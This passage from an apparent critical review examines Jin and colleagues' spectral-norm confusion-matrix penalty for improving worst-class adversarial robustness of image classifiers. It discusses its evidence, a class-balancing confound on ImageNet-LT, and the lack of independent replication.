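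Using the much noisier confusion matrix of each batch also made little difference to accuracy. The exact pattern of confusion may therefore matter less than the extra weight on mistakes in weak classes. An experiment could test this by giving every mistake in a class the same extra weight, whichever wrong label the network predicted. Jin and colleagues report neither such a test nor the spectral norm of the confusion matrix before and after training. They do show that the matrix of a WideResNet-34-10 looks more even with the penalty than with TRADES.

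### Different worst classes in training and testing

One reason Jin and colleagues give for the penalty is that the weakest class in training can differ from the weakest class in testing. Their evidence for this comes from a single adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

They next compared the class accuracies on the two sets of images after fine-tuning with FRL, FAAL and the penalty, using the covariance and the Kendall rank correlation. The Kendall correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on all 45 pairs of classes and −1 if they disagree on all of them. Both measures were lower after FRL and FAAL than after the penalty. Jin and colleagues conclude that explicit reweighting can widen the mismatch and so limit how far the worst class improves.

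Covariance is a poor measure of agreement between the two rankings because it falls whenever the classes become more equal. If every class moved halfway towards the average on both sets of images, the covariance would drop to a quarter, although neither ranking had changed. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem directly, but when the classes are close together, small random differences can change their order. Some loss of agreement is therefore a natural result of making a network fairer.

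This can't easily explain the whole difference between the methods. In the main experiment, the penalty and FAAL left almost the same gap between the best and worst classes, so we expect random variation to affect their rankings about equally.

The mismatch may not do much harm. If it seriously limited reweighting, FAAL should have done clearly worse than the penalty on the test images, but their worst-class accuracies were nearly the same. The criticism also applies less well to FRL, which Xu and colleagues designed to measure each class's errors on held-out images. Computing the penalty's confusion matrix on held-out images instead of training images would directly test how much the mismatch matters.

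### Unattacked images and rare classes

The penalty can also use a confusion matrix of mistakes on unperturbed images. Jin and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and divided the classes into thirds by difficulty. Clean accuracy on the hardest third rose from 59.4% to 62.3%, while the easiest third fell from 93.1% to 91.5% and the middle third from 81.1% to 79.6%. Average accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Two earlier methods raised accuracy on the hardest third by about 2 points and lowered the average slightly.

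On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-34-10 gained 1.1 points on the hardest third of classes and lost 0.9 on the easiest third. In both cases, the penalty raised accuracy on harder classes, lowered it on easier ones, and left the average almost unchanged.

The largest change came on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others only a few. For a ResNeXt-50 network, the penalty raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 8.9% to 31.2% and on the middle group from 38.4% to 45.5%. Accuracy on the most common classes fell from 66.1% to 61.3%.

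Much of this gain may come from class balancing rather than the spectral norm. The penalty divides each class's total loss by the number of images in the class, as ordinary class balancing does. Even before the spectral-norm weights are applied, a mistake in a class with 10 images counts 100 times as much as one in a class with 1,000. The experiment compares the penalty only with an untreated baseline, so it can't separate the two effects.

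### Later work and replication

Two later papers extend the idea. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions by a vote over noisy copies of an image. The paper derives a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral regularisation to datasets with rare classes. Both papers share authors with the original, so neither is an independent replication.

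A limited search found no other group that has replicated the results or compared the penalty with other methods. *GF-Score* cites several methods for robust fairness, but it scores networks from a public leaderboard and doesn't compare those methods with one another.

Jin and colleagues have published their code, and the missing control would need little computation. At the speeds they report, five fine-tuning runs with the penalty and five without would take less than five hours, not counting the attacks needed to test the networks.
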